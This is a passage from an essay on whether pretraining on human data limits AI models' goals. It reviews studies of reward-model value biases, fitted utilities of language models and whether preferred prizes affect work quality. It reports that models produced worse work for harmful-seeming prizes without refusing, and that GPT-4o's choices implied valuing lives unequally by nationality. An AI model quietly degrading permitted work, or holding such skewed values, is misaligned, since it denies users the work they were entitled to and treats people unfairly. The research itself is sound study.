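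The experiments with a simulated humanoid support part of his case, because recordings of people helped the general controller find useful movements among a vast number of useless ones. But the specialists, each trained on a single reward without human data, still earned more reward on average. An agent can therefore learn what is relevant to a single goal without human examples, at least in a simulator where it can easily practise many times.

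His argument does give a good reason to expect competence skew in a pretrained model. If the model learned what is relevant from human aims, it may overlook actions that are useful only for a strange goal. For example, a model trained on the behavior of ordinary shopkeepers might never try adjusting the price of the day's last sale to make the day's total a prime number. If it succeeded once a prompt mentioned this option, that would show it had lacked only the idea.

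Some participants in online forum discussions of AI alignment make a narrower claim than Heylighen's. They suggest that systems trained on human data might be the only generally intelligent ones, and that such systems lack strong orthogonality, so developers couldn't necessarily direct them at arbitrary targets. "Strong" here means something closer to construction and switching for one family of machines than to Arbital's strong form. An objector replied that reinforcement learning might also lead to general intelligence, and that training on human data had merely succeeded first. The answer was that the claim would still matter if, for a substantial period, every general AI came from human data.

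Defenders of the thesis can reply that it never covered every design. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to adapt this design to care about making enormous diamonds, but some other design could have that goal. This reply successfully defends the existence claim, but it doesn't answer the forum view, which is about the machines people will actually have. If those machines were all clumsy at inhuman goals for the next decade, the possibility of a better paperclip maximiser would matter little in practice during that time.

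### Inherited leanings

Heylighen is right that models pick up some values from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) found such values in reward models, which developers use to score a language model's responses during post-training. A developer makes a reward model by further training an existing language model on pairs of responses, labeled to show which one people preferred.

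Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the best things and half about the worst. For the prompts about the best things, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium effect.

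The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already had the same leanings. To see how long these leanings last, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from both pretrained models on identical data. The gap narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 labelled pairs to mitigate the difference. A large gap remained in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method may have helped preserve it.

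Love and success are both ordinary human values, so this experiment shows that pretraining affects which human values a model favours, but not whether a model could favour or pursue an inhuman one. It also reveals a difficulty in training a model towards a strange aim that no simple calculation can score. If the developer used a reward model as the judge, the reward model's inherited leanings would become part of the reward. Prime takings avoid this problem because a few lines of arithmetic can score them.

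Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, examined whether language models' preferences fit together. They took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. For each model, they then gave every outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

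probability of choosing x over y = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlapping pretraining data, but similar post-training could also have contributed.

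Some of the preferences were ones hardly anyone would defend. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If this ranking came from human text, then a model trained on such text can end up with values that very few people hold. Training on human data may therefore not reliably produce human-like inclinations, even where it limits competence.

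### Preferences that don't affect the work

A model's stated preferences would matter most for competence if it worked harder for outcomes it preferred. Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between models' preferences and their free-form answers. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still stated preferences, so they don't measure how well a model would do a job.

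Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the quality of the work itself. They fitted utilities for seven models by a similar method, and the utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese for an imaginary competition. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in whether the sponsor would reward a win by funding an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models judged the two pieces without knowing the prizes.

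They also tried other changes to the prompt, to make sure that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model preferred | A prize it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong urging to do well | No urging | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
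| A harmful cause as the prize | No prize | 40.5% |

A preferred prize made no detectable difference, as the 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes 50%. Even offering to save 1,000 lives didn't lead to better writing than offering no prize. Strong urging improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve. Letting the models reason before writing the essays didn't make the preferred prizes more effective.

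These results mildly support the switching claim. If the quality of a model's work depends on its instructions and hardly at all on its preferences, the model doesn't need to favour prime totals to pursue them well. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, because of the cost, and stronger models' preferences might affect their work more.

Pieces written for harmful prizes were worse than those written for no prize, even though Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before the judging. Training a model to avoid harm can apparently reduce the quality of its work without making it refuse. A model might also do worse work toward a bizarre goal if the goal looked harmful or suspicious.

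In all these trials, the aim was to write a good essay, abstract, report or translation. A more direct test of strange goals would keep the prize fixed and change the aim. The tester could ask for an essay in which no sentence has more than twelve words, which some editors would like, and then for one in which every sentence has a prime number of words. After adjusting both scores for difficulty, the tester could repeat the requests with the strong urging that worked for Zhou and Ackerman. If the urging closed the gap between the scores, the model would have had the skill to write sentences of prime length but not fully used it without the urging.
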